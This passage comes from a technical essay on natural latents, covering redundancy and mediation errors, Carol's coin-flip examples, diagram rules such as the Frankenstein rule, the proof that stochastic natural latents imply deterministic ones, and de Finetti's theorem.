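Leaving 7% of the mutual information unexplained reduces the redundancy error by about 40%. For the latent that minimizes the largest of the three errors, that error is 0.159 bits, so no latent over this pair is natural to within a tenth of a bit.

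The redundancy error of the best exact mediator rises as the observables become more alike. It approaches half a bit as ρ approaches 1, but is zero when they are identical. The post concludes that a fully shared concept incurs the most error when agreement is nearly perfect. This is true in absolute terms, but the mutual information grows without limit while the error doesn't. At ρ = 0.999, the observables have 4.48 bits of mutual information, and the best balanced latent has errors of only 0.21 bits. The effect also doesn't occur with noisy copies of a single bit. Their best exact mediator has a redundancy error of 0.211 bits when the copy is wrong 18% of the time, but only 0.035 bits when it is wrong 1% of the time, and the error goes to zero as the noise does.

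The *Introduction* to the same series previews the case where each observable is a list of normally distributed measurements. A change of coordinates splits the two lists into independent pairs of numbers, each with its own correlation. The best latent reduces every strong correlation to the same residual level and carries no information about pairs whose correlation is already below that level. If the correlations weaken as two observers move apart, their best shared concept should lose whole components one at a time instead of becoming evenly less precise.

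## Two batches of coin flips: measuring and combining small errors

When its conditions hold exactly, the theorem guarantees that any mediator determines any redund. Wentworth and Lorell prove that this guarantee weakens gradually as the conditions become less exact, and they quantify the effect with a coin example. The theorem would be of little use if it failed as soon as its conditions were slightly off.

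Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and takes the median of each batch. If heads is 1 and tails is 0, the median is just the side that came up more often. (A batch with exactly 500 heads counts as heads.)

The observables X₁ and X₂ are the two batches. The bias, Λ, is an exact mediator because the flips are independent given the bias. The median of the first batch, Λ′, is almost a redund because the first batch determines it and, unless the coin is nearly fair, the second batch will have the same median.

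### The redundancy error of the median

The error is H(Λ′|X₂), the uncertainty about the first median for someone who has seen only the second batch. The order of the flips doesn't matter, so we can replace the batches with their numbers of heads, N₁ and N₂. With a uniform prior on the bias, N₂ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to n = 1,000, and

P[N₁ = a | N₂ = b] = C(a + b, a) · C(2n − a − b, n − a) / C(2n + 1, n),

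where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m.

If the second batch has 600 heads, the first batch's median is almost certainly heads. About 0.1 bits of uncertainty remain if the second batch has 550 heads, about 0.7 bits if it has 520, and 1 bit if it has 500. Wentworth and Lorell's script averages over all 1,001 possible counts and gets 0.058 bits.

A rough argument gives nearly the same figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about ±1/√1000, or ±0.03. The median is therefore uncertain only if the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53, which has a prior probability of 0.06. Within that range the uncertainty is roughly one bit, so the average uncertainty should be about 0.06 bits. *Natural Latents The Math*, the 2023 post where the example first appeared, notes that the agreement is closer than such a rough argument could be expected to give. The argument does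 correctly show that halving the error takes four times as many flips.

The median isn't a natural latent, because it leaves most of the dependence between the two batches unexplained. The batches have about 3.9 bits of mutual information, and about 2.9 bits remain once the median is known. But the theorem requires only a mediator and a redund, which can be different latents.

### The error of a diagram

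Wentworth and Lorell prove the approximate theorem with diagrams, so we need the error of a diagram in a form that is easy to add up. For a graph over variables Y₁, …, Yₘ, let pa(i) be the parents of Yᵢ, the variables with arrows into it. The error is

D(P[Y] ‖ ∏ᵢ P[Yᵢ | Y_pa(i)]).

Number the variables so that every arrow points from a lower number to a higher one, and write Y₍<ᵢ₎ for all the variables before Yᵢ. The chain rule of probability, P[Y] = ∏ᵢ P[Yᵢ | Y₍<ᵢ₎], holds for any distribution. Dividing one product by the other and taking the average logarithm gives

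error = Σᵢ I(Yᵢ; Y₍<ᵢ₎ | Y_pa(i)).

So each variable contributes one term, the information that earlier variables give about it beyond what its parents give. No term can be negative.

For the mediation graph X₁ ← Λ → X₂, we can order the variables as Λ, X₁, X₂. The first term is zero because no variable comes before Λ, and the second is zero because the only variable before X₁ is its parent, Λ. The third term is I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the mediation error.

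The same formula shows why the error of Y ← X → Y is H(Y|X). With the variables in the order X, Y, Y, only the last term can be positive. It equals H(Y|X) because, once X is known, the first copy of Y removes all the remaining uncertainty about the second.

### Why errors add: the Frankenstein rule

Suppose a distribution satisfies several graphs over the same variables, and the variables can be ordered so that every arrow in every graph points forward. We can then build a new graph by choosing, for each variable, which old graph to copy its incoming arrows from. The distribution also satisfies the new graph, with an error no greater than the sum of the old graphs' errors. Wentworth and Lorell call this the Frankenstein rule.

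The proof uses the one-term-per-variable form. Let

eᵢⱼ = I(Yᵢ; Y₍<ᵢ₎ | Y_paⱼ(i))

be the term for variable i in graph j, where paⱼ(i) are its parents in that graph. All the graphs respect the same ordering, so Y₍<ᵢ₎ is the same set in every one of them. The error of graph j is εⱼ = Σᵢ eᵢⱼ. If the new graph takes the parents of variable i from graph σ(i), its error is

Σᵢ eᵢ,σ(i) ≤ Σᵢ Σⱼ eᵢⱼ = Σⱼ εⱼ.

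The inequality holds because the right-hand side contains every term on the left, plus others that are at least zero. This completes the proof. The bound is looser than necessary because it includes all the terms for each variable, while the new graph uses only one.

We can test this on three single flips of Carol's coin, each of which is nearly independent of the other two, with an error of 0.126 bits. We can draw three graphs, each of which isolates one flip and connects the other two with an arrow. If we take each flip's incoming arrows from the graph that isolates it, we get a graph with no arrows, which treats all three flips as independent. The simple bound on its error is 3 × 0.126 = 0.377 bits. The first flip in the ordering has no predecessors, so its term is zero, and we can improve the bound to 0.252 bits. The true error is 0.208 bits.

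The rule fails if the graphs don't share an ordering of the variables. For example, any two variables satisfy both A → B and B → A exactly. If we took A's incoming arrows from the first graph and B's from the second, the combined graph would have no arrows, which would wrongly imply that every pair of variables is independent.

### Other ways to change a diagram

Under the simplest rule, re-rooting, a chain can start at any of its variables. The graph X₁ ← Λ → X₂ has the same error as X₁ → Λ → X₂, because P[Λ] P[X₁|Λ] and P[X₁] P[Λ|X₁] both equal P[X₁, Λ]. The second graph describes another order for calculating the same probabilities, and doesn't imply that the first batch of flips causes the coin's bias.

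Factorisation transfer concerns two distributions. If Q satisfies a graph exactly and D(P‖Q) ≤ ε, then P satisfies the graph with an error of at most ε. For example, Carol's coin might wear slightly as she flips it, so that her model Q, with a fixed bias, isn't quite right. If the true distribution over the flips and the bias is within 0.01 bits of her model, the true mediation error is at most 0.01 bits. To prove the rule, split D(P‖Q) into the error of the graph for P plus

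Σᵢ E[D(P[Yᵢ | Y_pa(i)] ‖ Q[Yᵢ | Y_pa(i)])].

The second part is never negative, so among distributions that fit the graph, the one closest to P is the product of P's own conditional probabilities.

The bookkeeping rule is that if every distribution that satisfies graph G₁ exactly also satisfies graph G₂ exactly, then for any distribution P, the error of G₂ is no greater than that of G₁. To prove this, let Q be the product that G₁ prescribes for P. Q satisfies G₁ and therefore G₂, so by factorisation transfer the error of G₂ is at most D(P‖Q), which is the error of G₁. For example, adding an arrow never increases the error.

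Reversing arrows takes more care. An early version of the bookkeeping rules allowed any rearrangement of arrows within a fully connected group of variables, until a commenter noticed that this was too permissive. Let A and C be independent fair coin tosses, and let B record whether they match. The graph A → B ← C is exact. A and B form a fully connected group, but reversing the arrow between them gives a graph which implies that A and C are independent given B. Anyone who knows B can work out A from C, so the error is 1 bit.

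Stitching joins two graphs that share only some of their variables, such as a model of a control system and a model of its environment that both include the sensors and actuators. Y denotes the shared variables, and X and Z denote the variables private to the first and second graphs. The stitched graph's error is at most the sum of the two graphs' errors and I(X;Z|Y), the dependence between the private variables given the shared ones. The variables must have an ordering consistent with both graphs, and no shared variable may have private parents in both.

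The term I(X;Z|Y) rules out hidden three-way relations. Suppose the shared variable is one flip of a fair coin, Alice's latent is an unrelated coin toss, and Bob's latent records whether her toss matches the flip. Each latent is independent of the flip, so a graph of the flip and either latent with no arrows is exact. But the two latents together determine the flip, so stitching these graphs into one with no arrows would give an error of 1 bit. One commenter showed how to replace the stitching step in the 2023 proof with repeated uses of the Frankenstein rule, and sketched an argument that this always works.

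The last rule adds a variable that the graph already nearly determines. If a graph containing X has error ε′, attaching a copy of Y as a child of X gives a graph with error at most ε′ + H(Y|X). Wentworth and Lorell call this the dangly bit lemma. By the chain rule, the error increases by I(Y;Z|X), where Z is everything else in the graph. This is at most H(Y|X), the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known.

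### From the bias to the median

The approximate theorem now takes three steps. Start with X₁ ← Λ → X₂, whose error is the mediation error, ε_med. Attach a copy of Λ′ to X₁, at a cost of at most H(Λ′|X₁), and another to X₂, at a cost of at most H(Λ′|X₂). This gives

Λ′ ← X₁ ← Λ → X₂ → Λ′.

Then remove X₁ and X₂. Dropping variables from two distributions never increases the KL divergence between them, and what is left of the product satisfies Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′. By factorisation transfer, the true distribution satisfies that graph with no more error than we have accumulated so far. The error of Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′ is H(Λ′|Λ), so

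H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂).

If neither redundancy error exceeds ε_red, the right-hand side is at most ε_med + 2ε_red, which is how Wentworth and Lorell state the theorem. For Carol's coin this comes to 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

Improving this to 0.058 bits is left as an exercise. The solution is to keep the two redundancy errors separate. The first batch determines the median, so H(Λ′|X₁) is zero, and only the second batch's error of 0.058 bits remains.

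The same inequality has a short proof without graphs. Split the uncertainty about the redund according to what X₁ reveals:

H(Λ′|Λ) = H(Λ′|Λ, X₁) + I(Λ′;X₁|Λ).

The first term is at most H(Λ′|X₁), because extra knowledge can't increase entropy on average. For the second, adding X₂ to Λ′ can only increase the information, so

I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′,X₂;X₁|Λ) = I(X₂;X₁|Λ) + I(Λ′;X₁|Λ,X₂).

Here I(X₂;X₁|Λ) is the mediation error, and the last term is at most H(Λ′|X₂). Adding everything up gives the bound.

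The true value of H(Λ′|Λ) for Carol's coin is about 0.041 bits. In this version, the bound for her coin loses accuracy only at the last step, which replaces H(Λ′|Λ,X₂) with H(Λ′|X₂) and so discards the knowledge of the bias. Someone who knows the exact bias has to allow only for chance in the first batch, while someone who has seen only the second batch must also allow for an equal amount of chance in that batch, which makes the error larger by a factor of √2.

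The diagrams are more convenient than the algebra when there are other variables to keep track of. *Natural Latents The Math* extends its version of the theorem to a world with variables besides the two observables by adding a variable Z to every graph, and the proof hardly changes. The algebra would need a new condition in every term.

Smaller multiples of the errors would not suffice in general. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent bits that are almost always 0, each with small entropy ε, and let Λ′ be the pair (X₁, X₂). A constant is an exact mediator because the bits are independent. The pair has ε bits of uncertainty given either observable and 2ε given the constant, which is exactly the sum of the two redundancy errors.

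### Two thousand observables

Carol could also treat each of her 2,000 flips as a separate observable. No single flip reveals much about the median, so strong redundancy fails. Weak redundancy looks easy to satisfy because it lets us use all the flips except one.

Wentworth and Lorell used this form in March 2025. With n observables, their argument bounds I(Λ′;X|Λ), the information about the data that the redund contains and the mediator lacks. If the redund is a function of the data, as a median is, this equals H(Λ′|Λ). The chain rule splits it into n pieces, one for each observable:

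I(Λ′;X|Λ) = Σⱼ I(Λ′;Xⱼ | X₍<ⱼ₎, Λ).

To show that a piece is small, we need the redundancy condition for its observable Xⱼ, which is that Xⱼ adds little information about the latent once the other observables are known. Each use of the condition adds at most ε_med + ε_red to the error if the two latents are independent given the data, so the total is at most n(ε_med + ε_red). The diagram proof has the same structure, with one graph for each observable and the Frankenstein rule to combine all n.

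Let Λ′ now be the median of all 2,000 flips. A single flip can change it only if the other 1,999 are as evenly split as possible, with 999 heads. Under the uniform prior, this has a probability of 1/2,000, and the median is then uncertain by about one bit without the missing flip. The redundancy error is only 0.0005 bits, but with 2,000 observables the bound is 1 bit. This equals the entropy of the median, so the bound is uninformative.

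Adding more flips doesn't reduce the total error, because each error shrinks in proportion to 1/n while the number of errors grows in proportion to n. Dividing the flips into two halves solves this problem. The table compares, in bits, the two bounds with the true uncertainty about the median given the bias.

| Flips | Bound with single flips | Bound with two halves | True H(Λ′ ∣ Λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
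| 2,000 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.029 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| 200,000 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

*Natural Latents The Math* calls its general bound somewhat unimpressive for this reason and suggests the same remedy. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* points out that comparing two agents' latents requires strong redundancy over only two or three variables.

A better proof couldn't remove the growth with n. Suppose there are n independent bits, each with a small entropy ε, and Λ′ is a complete copy of them. Seeing all but one of the bits leaves only ε bits of uncertainty about Λ′. A constant mediates exactly, because the bits are independent, but it leaves all nε bits of uncertainty. With a thousand such bits, Λ′ misses weak redundancy by only ε, while the mediator leaves 1,000ε bits of it undetermined.

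### Is the list of rules complete?

The standard d-separation test follows the paths between variables in a single graph to find every conditional independence that the graph implies. With the bookkeeping rule, the test also applies to graphs that hold only approximately. If a graph implies that A and B are independent given C, then I(A;B|C) is at most the graph's error.

Wentworth and Lorell's rules go further by combining several graphs that all describe the same distribution. The usual tools for this are the graphoid axioms, which derive new statements of conditional independence from old ones. One of them, contraction, says that if A is independent of B given C, and of D given B and C, then A is independent of B and D together given C. Its approximate form is the chain rule,

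I(A;B,D|C) = I(A;B|C) + I(A;D|B,C),

so here too the errors add. Another axiom is the Intersection property, which non-constant redunds violate. One reader who set out to reprove the main theorem from memory with the graphoid axioms needed two or three days and got weaker error bounds. With the diagrams, the reader reported, it was relatively little work.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, asked whether all such rules can be classified. One precise version of this question is how hard it is to decide whether a given graph follows from a set of others. If a few basic moves could generate every valid inference in a reasonable number of steps, every valid inference would at least have a proof that is quick to check.

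For exact independence, no finite list of such rules can be complete. Any statement that A and B are independent given C can be drawn as a graph, so working out which graphs follow from others includes the general problem of which conditional independences imply which others. Milan Studený proved in 1992 that no finite list of axioms like the graphoid ones is enough for this problem, and Cheuk Ting Li proved in 2022 that no algorithm can solve it in every case. Wentworth and Lorell don't need a complete list to prove their own theorems, but a graph that someone fails to derive from these rules may still follow from the premises.

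Kosoy also asked whether the rules come from something more abstract. Markov categories are a branch of category theory in which random processes are boxes connected by wires, and one can prove facts about probability by rearranging the wires. Some of the rules might hold for Bayes nets but not in this more general setting. A commenter who had spent a summer on the idea reported that the rule for joint independence, illustrated above with three flips, follows from the basic definitions, but expected that the Frankenstein rule would have to be assumed separately.

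### Where KL divergence is awkward

Except for factorisation transfer, the rules compare a single distribution with products built from its own probabilities. KL divergence suits this because it splits into one term per variable. It is less suited to moving between distributions because it isn't a metric (a measure that behaves like distance).

Consider three coins that land heads with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. The divergence of the first from the second is 0.74 bits, but in the other direction it is 0.53 bits. The divergence of the second from the third is 0.21 bits. If these were distances, the first coin could be at most 0.74 + 0.21 = 0.95 bits from the third, but its divergence from the third is 2.33 bits.

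*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a much more extreme case, a million-bit channel that Alice trusts and Bob doesn't. In Alice's distribution, the graph in which the output determines the input has a tiny error. Factorisation transfer requires that graph to hold exactly, so it can't carry the graph over to Bob's distribution, even though the two distributions are only about 50 bits apart.

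*Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) switched from KL to the Jensen–Shannon divergence after a result about resampling turned out to fail under KL. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mean of two distributions' KL divergences from their average. It is the same in both directions and never exceeds 1 bit, and its square root is a metric. By this measure, Alice's and Bob's distributions are almost as far apart as possible, which fits the fact that they expect completely different outputs. But the Jensen–Shannon divergence doesn't split into separate terms for each variable as KL does, so the proof of the Frankenstein rule no longer works as it stands.

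## Latents that contain chance: the stochastic and deterministic versions

Suppose half the plants are tulips, with heights in classes 1 to 5 and colours in classes 1 to 6. The other half are sunflowers, with heights in classes 6 to 10 and colours in classes 5 to 10. Within each species, every combination of height and colour is equally common, so the species mediates exactly between them. Height still determines the species, but a third of the plants are orange (colour class 5 or 6), and these are equally likely to be either species. Colour therefore leaves, on average, 1/3 bit of uncertainty about the species.

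A latent can remove this redundancy error if it equals the species when the colour determines the species, and is set by a coin toss when the colour class is 5 or 6. Once the colour is known, height gives no further information about the latent, so I(Λ;X₁|X₂) is zero.

The coin creates two new errors. A sixth of the plants labelled "tulip" are sunflowers, all of them orange, so height and colour are still related within the label, and the mediation error is 0.317 bits. The other redundancy error, I(Λ;X₂|X₁), is also 0.317 bits, because the colour of a tall plant affects the chance that it is labelled a sunflower.

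By the deterministic measure, the coin only makes the latent worse. Nobody can predict the toss from the colour, so H(Λ|X₂) is still 1/3 bit, and H(Λ|X₁) rises from 0 to 0.65 bits.

### Noise unrelated to the data

The stochastic conditions also allow a latent to include noise unrelated to the observables. In an addition to their 2023 post, Wentworth and Lorell consider 1,000 flips of a biased coin. The bias is an approximate natural latent, and so is the bias combined with the roll of a die or with the rainfall in Honolulu on 7 April 2033.

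If Alice's latent includes the die roll and Bob's includes the rainfall, neither latent determines the other. They match only in what they imply about the flips, so once you know one latent, learning the other adds almost no information about X.

The 2023 post removes such noise by putting a latent in "standard form", which replaces each value of Λ with the distribution P[X|Λ] that it implies. All the rainfall totals that go with a given bias imply the same distribution, so they merge into one value. Exact natural latents are unique in standard form. In a later comment on the post, its authors said they had largely stopped using standard form.

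### Resampling

Even this limited uniqueness depends on the two latents being independent given X. Otherwise, Bob's latent could record whether Alice's coin toss matches some feature of the data, as in the stitching example. Neither latent alone would reveal that feature, but the two together would, so Alice's mediator would not account for what Bob's latent can reveal about X.

Resampling solves this problem because Alice's fresh draw from P[Λ|X] contains a new toss unrelated to Bob's latent. The new latent has the same joint distribution with X as the old one, so it has the same errors. The 2023 post needed this step because its latents could contain chance, and its theorem would have been false without it.

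A different construction resamples the observables by drawing a new height from P[X₁|X₂] and a new colour from P[X₂|X₁]. The latent X′ is the new pair. In the original field, which has no orange plants, X′ for a tulip is the height and colour of a random tulip. X′ is an exact stochastic natural latent here because it contains only the species and noise.

Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that X′ is always an approximate natural latent if any approximate natural latent exists. They later reported a proof for strong redundancy over three or more observables, but the weak redundancy case remained open. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* develops the construction, which is appealing because it needs only P[X] and no search over possible latents. But X′ is far from deterministic. In the field example, someone who knows a plant's height still has log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits of uncertainty about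 X′.

### What determinism adds

The deterministic version excludes the Honolulu rainfall, which gives a stronger form of uniqueness. If Λ and Λ′ are both deterministic natural latents with no error above ε, the approximate theorem applies in both directions:

H(Λ|Λ′) ≤ 3ε and H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ 3ε.

When two natural latents over X are deterministic, each nearly determines the other, not just what the other implies about X. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* argues that this makes them a natural choice for agents who need to agree on a common vocabulary. The deterministic version also has shorter proofs and better bounds, but it loses the resampling construction.

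Requiring a latent to be deterministic can also exclude a variable that people would find natural. In an example from a comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a low temperature fogs a mirror and causes goose pimples. Suppose there are 20 equally likely temperatures, the mirror fogs at the coldest ten, and goose pimples appear at the coldest nine. Temperature mediates exactly, and its stochastic redundancy errors are 0.23 and 0.24 bits. But a foggy mirror leaves ten possible temperatures, so the deterministic error is at least 3.32 bits.

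A cruder latent, which records only whether it is cold enough to fog the mirror, has no mediation error. The mirror determines it, and the skin leaves only 0.24 bits of uncertainty about it. Another commenter pointed out that this works only because the two signals change at almost the same temperature.

### Does one kind guarantee the other?

When a stochastic natural latent is exact, the group label is an exact deterministic natural latent. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent with small errors exists, so does a deterministic one with errors not much larger.

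An obvious approach is to round the latent to discard its noisiest digits, but it is hard to know how many to discard. Neither of Carol's batches of flips determines the later digits of her coin's bias, but keeping only whether the coin favours heads discards too much, as the median did.

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, start with latents that exist for any pair of observables. A constant has an error of I(X₁;X₂), and a copy of either observable has an error equal to the conditional entropy of that observable given the other. The best deterministic latent therefore has no error larger than

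min[I(X₁;X₂), H(X₁|X₂), H(X₂|X₁)].

A commenter showed that a stochastic latent's error isn't always at least a fixed fraction of this minimum, a bound that would have implied the conjecture. The counterexample is two strings of 2k random bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are independent. All three quantities are k bits, which can be as large as you like, but the shared half is an exact natural latent, with zero error.

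Numerical searches still supported the conjecture. Among pairs of two-valued observables, Harwood and Gillen found that the best deterministic latent's total error was at most about 1.82 times the best stochastic latent's. A search over three-valued observables found no larger ratio.

A pair of observables comes close to this ratio when one is a noisy copy of the other that is wrong 11% of the time. The pair's mutual information and conditional entropy are both almost exactly 0.5 bits, so a constant latent and a latent that copies one observable each have a total error of 0.5 bits, and no function of the pair does better. A stochastic latent can have a lower error. Suppose the latent equals one of the two observables, chosen at random, nine times in ten and is otherwise the result of a coin toss, with no record of which happened. Its mediation error is 0.070 bits and its redundancy errors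 are 0.103 bits each, for a total of 0.275 bits.

If the latent also recorded where its value came from, its total error would again be 0.5 bits, the average of the errors of the latents it mixes.

### A proof, a flaw and a partial repair

In August 2025 *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof with a factor of 9. The proof first resampled the latent from a single observable, drawing it from P[Λ|X₂] instead of P[Λ|X]. This resampling, which the coin toss for orange plants also does, reduces one redundancy error to zero. The proof then improved the latent until no error could fall without another rising. According to the proof, any two values of the resulting latent that could occur with the same data could be merged without increasing any error, which would leave a function of the observables.

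The first step relied on a theorem in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which says that the other redundancy error after resampling is at most nine times the sum of the original two errors. To prove it, Wentworth and Lorell replaced the latent with a blank most of the time, which shrinks all the errors by the same factor. They then treated the tiny KL errors as squared distances and used ordinary geometry.

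Harwood and Gillen spent about 20 hours on the proof before they found the flaw. KL divergence approximates a squared distance only when the ratio of the two distributions' probabilities is close to 1. Blanking the latent makes both probabilities smaller but leaves their ratio unchanged, so the approximation may never become valid.

The theorem was also false. As a counterexample, suppose one plant in a million in the original field is a dwarf sunflower, with a tulip's height and a sunflower's colour. The latent is a flag that goes up with a tiny probability c if the plant has a tulip's colour, and never otherwise. Height adds no information about the flag once the colour is known, and colour adds only about 1.4c millionths of a bit once the height is known, by sometimes revealing that the plant is a dwarf, for which the flag never goes up.

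Resampling the flag from height gives dwarfs almost the same chance of a flag as tulips. A flag is then almost impossible given only a sunflower's colour, but about half a million times more likely once the plant is also known to be short. The new redundancy error is about 18.9c millionths of a bit, 13 times the original total. If only one plant in a billion were a dwarf, the new error would be 20 times the original, and the ratio has no upper limit. KL divergence averages over what actually happens, so flagged dwarfs have almost no weight in the original error, but resampling makes such plants possible.

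Both pairs of researchers had found numerical counterexamples but at first blamed rounding errors. After checking with exact arithmetic, Wentworth and Lorell wrote in the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that they were more than 80% confident the flaw invalidated a large part of their theory. The flaw doesn't affect the translation theorem for deterministic latents, because that theorem's proof doesn't use resampling.

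They soon recovered a weaker result. Let Q be the distribution that results from making a latent depend on X₁ alone, and S the one from making it depend on X₂ alone. Let R be the result of doing the first and then the second. Then

D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S).

So the two operations together don't take the model much further from the original distribution P than they do separately. The failed theorem needed a bound on D(Q‖R), which averages over the resampled distribution Q rather than over P. In the field with dwarfs, this is the average that flagged dwarfs affect.

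In October 2025 Lorell repaired the resampling step by switching to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so that the proof could add up distances between successive distributions. Under this measure, resampling from one observable removes one redundancy error and leaves each of the other two at no more than five times the original total error. The repair doesn't imply the corresponding bound for KL errors, so the original conjecture remained open.

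### The theorem and its constant

Lorell finally proved the conjecture in August 2026, after about a month of work with large language models. For any two observables with finitely many values, there is a function Γ of the observables such that every latent Λ satisfies

I(X₁;X₂|Γ) + H(Γ|X₁) + H(Γ|X₂) ≤ C [I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂)].

The constant C is the same for all distributions, however many values the observables have. The proof is written in Lean. A researcher who had independently written a formal statement of the conjecture confirmed that the proof also establishes that version. Lorell said the argument was unfit to present in prose, and it doesn't yet give a practical method for finding Γ.

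The first value of C was 1,771. Contributors using AI models reduced it to 698 and then, within weeks, to 96. It can't go below about 1.95, because for at least one distribution the best deterministic latent is that much worse than the best stochastic one. Lorell expects the true value to be between 2 and 5.

The size of the constant C matters in practice. With C = 96, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.001 bits guarantees that there is a deterministic one with a total error of less than 0.1 bits. But the bias of Carol's coin has stochastic redundancy errors of about half a bit for each batch, so the theorem guarantees only a deterministic latent with a total error of at most about 96 bits. That guarantee isn't useful here, because a latent that always takes the same value has a total error of only 3.9 bits.

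Another Lean proof covers any number of observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are. It applies to strong redundancy, weak redundancy and the versions in between.

### Why the theorem adds up the errors

One contributor wanted a stricter theorem, but it is false. It would require the deterministic latent to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, and would allow only the redundancy errors to grow by a constant factor.

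The counterexample uses a noisy copy that differs from the original with probability q. Let the latent reveal X₁ with probability λ and otherwise be blank. When it is blank, it explains none of the dependence, and when it isn't, it explains everything. Its errors are therefore

I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = (1 − λ) I(X₁;X₂), I(Λ;X₁|X₂) = λ h(q), I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = 0.

The table compares this latent with a constant and a full copy of X₁, for q = 0.18 and λ = 0.01. All values are in bits.

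| Latent | Mediation error | Deterministic redundancy total | Stochastic redundancy total | Mediation plus stochastic redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.320 | 0 | 0 | 0.320 |
| Blank 99% of the time | 0.317 | 0.168 | 0.007 | 0.324 |
| Copy of X₁ | 0 | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.680 |

The constant narrowly fails the stricter test, because it explains 0.003 bits less of the dependence than the partly blank latent does. Every other function of the observables has a total redundancy error of at least 0.680 bits. The four combinations of values form a cycle, 00, 01, 11, 10 and back to 00, in which each step changes only one observable. A function that isn't constant must change on at least two of the steps, since it has to return to its starting value. Each change adds h(q)/2, or 0.340 bits, to the uncertainty about the function's value for someone who knows only the unchanged observable.

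Among the deterministic latents that pass the test, a copy therefore has the smallest redundancy error, and that error is 100 times the partly blank latent's. In general the ratio is 1/λ, so no constant factor bounds it.

Adding the errors removes the problem. The partly blank latent's total is a weighted average of the totals for the constant and the copy, so at least one of those two must do as well or better. Here the constant does, with 0.320 bits against 0.324. Varying how often a stochastic latent is blank can place it at any point between two deterministic ones, while there are only finitely many options for a function of the observables. The problem arises under the stricter test because of the gaps between those options.

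The counterexample also fails if the deterministic latent is allowed somewhat larger errors. If it may have up to twice the mediation error, the constant latent qualifies whenever λ is at most 1/2. For larger λ, a copy has less than twice the redundancy error. Another possible strengthening keeps the sum but gives the mediation error a different weight from the redundancy errors. Lorell's theorem already implies a bound for each weight, but the bound gets worse as the weight moves away from 1, and the theorem does not establish whether a single constant would work for every weight.

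## Rolls of a die: de Finetti's theorem and the parameter as a latent

The examples with Carol's coin assumed that the coin has a bias and that the flips are independent given that bias. In 1928 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti derived both from the simpler assumption that the order of the flips doesn't matter.

### Exchangeability

Random variables X₁, …, Xₙ are exchangeable if reordering them never changes their joint distribution. For coin flips, this means all sequences with the same number of heads are equally likely. An infinite sequence is exchangeable if, for every n, its first n members are exchangeable.

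De Finetti calls such a sequence a random phenomenon in a paper that Alvarez-Melis and Broderick (2015) put into English in *A translation of "The characteristic function of a random phenomenon"*. Coin tosses and roulette qualify, but a marksman's shots don't, because practice and fatigue make the hits cluster. Rainy days don't qualify either, because they come in spells, and the days on which a neighbour shaves are excluded because they come at regular intervals.

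Exchangeable variables needn't be independent. Carol considers every bias equally likely, so a head on the first flip raises her probability of a head on the second from 1/2 to 2/3. But each ordering of two heads and a tail has probability 1/12.

De Finetti's theorem covers infinite exchangeable sequences of two-valued variables. For each one there is exactly one distribution μ over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that any particular sequence of n flips with h heads has probability

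P[x₁, …, xₙ] = ∫ θʰ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ dμ(θ).

This is the same as drawing a bias θ from μ and then flipping a coin with that bias n times, so the sequence is a mixture of independent, identically distributed sequences. Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage later extended the theorem to much more general variables. For a die, θ is a list of six probabilities that add up to 1, so only five of them are free.

### Infinite blocks

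The rolls are independent given θ, so θ mediates between any blocks of rolls. By the law of large numbers, the frequency of each face converges to its probability under θ. *De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes* (2025) combines both facts in one theorem.

Suppose X₁ is all the odd-numbered rolls of a die and X₂ is all the even-numbered ones. The limiting frequencies in each block equal θ with probability 1, so θ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), where f₁ and f₂ compute those frequencies. The parameter is therefore an exact natural latent. The same holds for any number of blocks, as long as each contains infinitely many rolls.

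This fits the earlier result that exact natural latents require some combinations of values to be impossible. Two infinite blocks with different limiting frequencies have zero probability of occurring together. With finite blocks of Carol's flips, every combination is possible, so the only redund is a constant.

### Half a bit that never goes away

No finite sample determines a continuous bias exactly. Infinitely many of its digits remain uncertain, so H(θ|X₁) is infinite. The stochastic redundancy error, I(θ;X₂|X₁), is finite, and we can calculate it from how quickly information about θ grows with sample size.

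Banerjee (2025), in *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth*, gives the standard formula for n independent observations and a parameter with d free numbers. Under certain regularity conditions, and in bits,

I(θ;X) ≈ (d/2) log₂ n + C,

where C depends on the prior and the model but not on n. For a coin, d is 1. With two batches of n flips, the constant cancels:

I(θ;X₂|X₁) = I(θ;X₁,X₂) − I(θ;X₁) ≈ ½ log₂ 2n − ½ log₂ n = ½ bit.

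Doubling the data narrows the uncertainty about the bias by a factor of √2, a gain of half a bit whether the batches have a thousand flips or a billion. For a six-sided die, the error is 2.5 bits.

Banerjee's conditions exclude biases very close to 0 or 1, but the formula also works for Carol's uniform prior, with C = −0.60. We can check its results for her prior against the exact value of I(θ;X), which is log₂(n + 1) − n/(2 ln 2) plus the average of log₂ C(n, h) over all possible numbers of heads h, where C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose h things from n. The table gives these exact values in bits.

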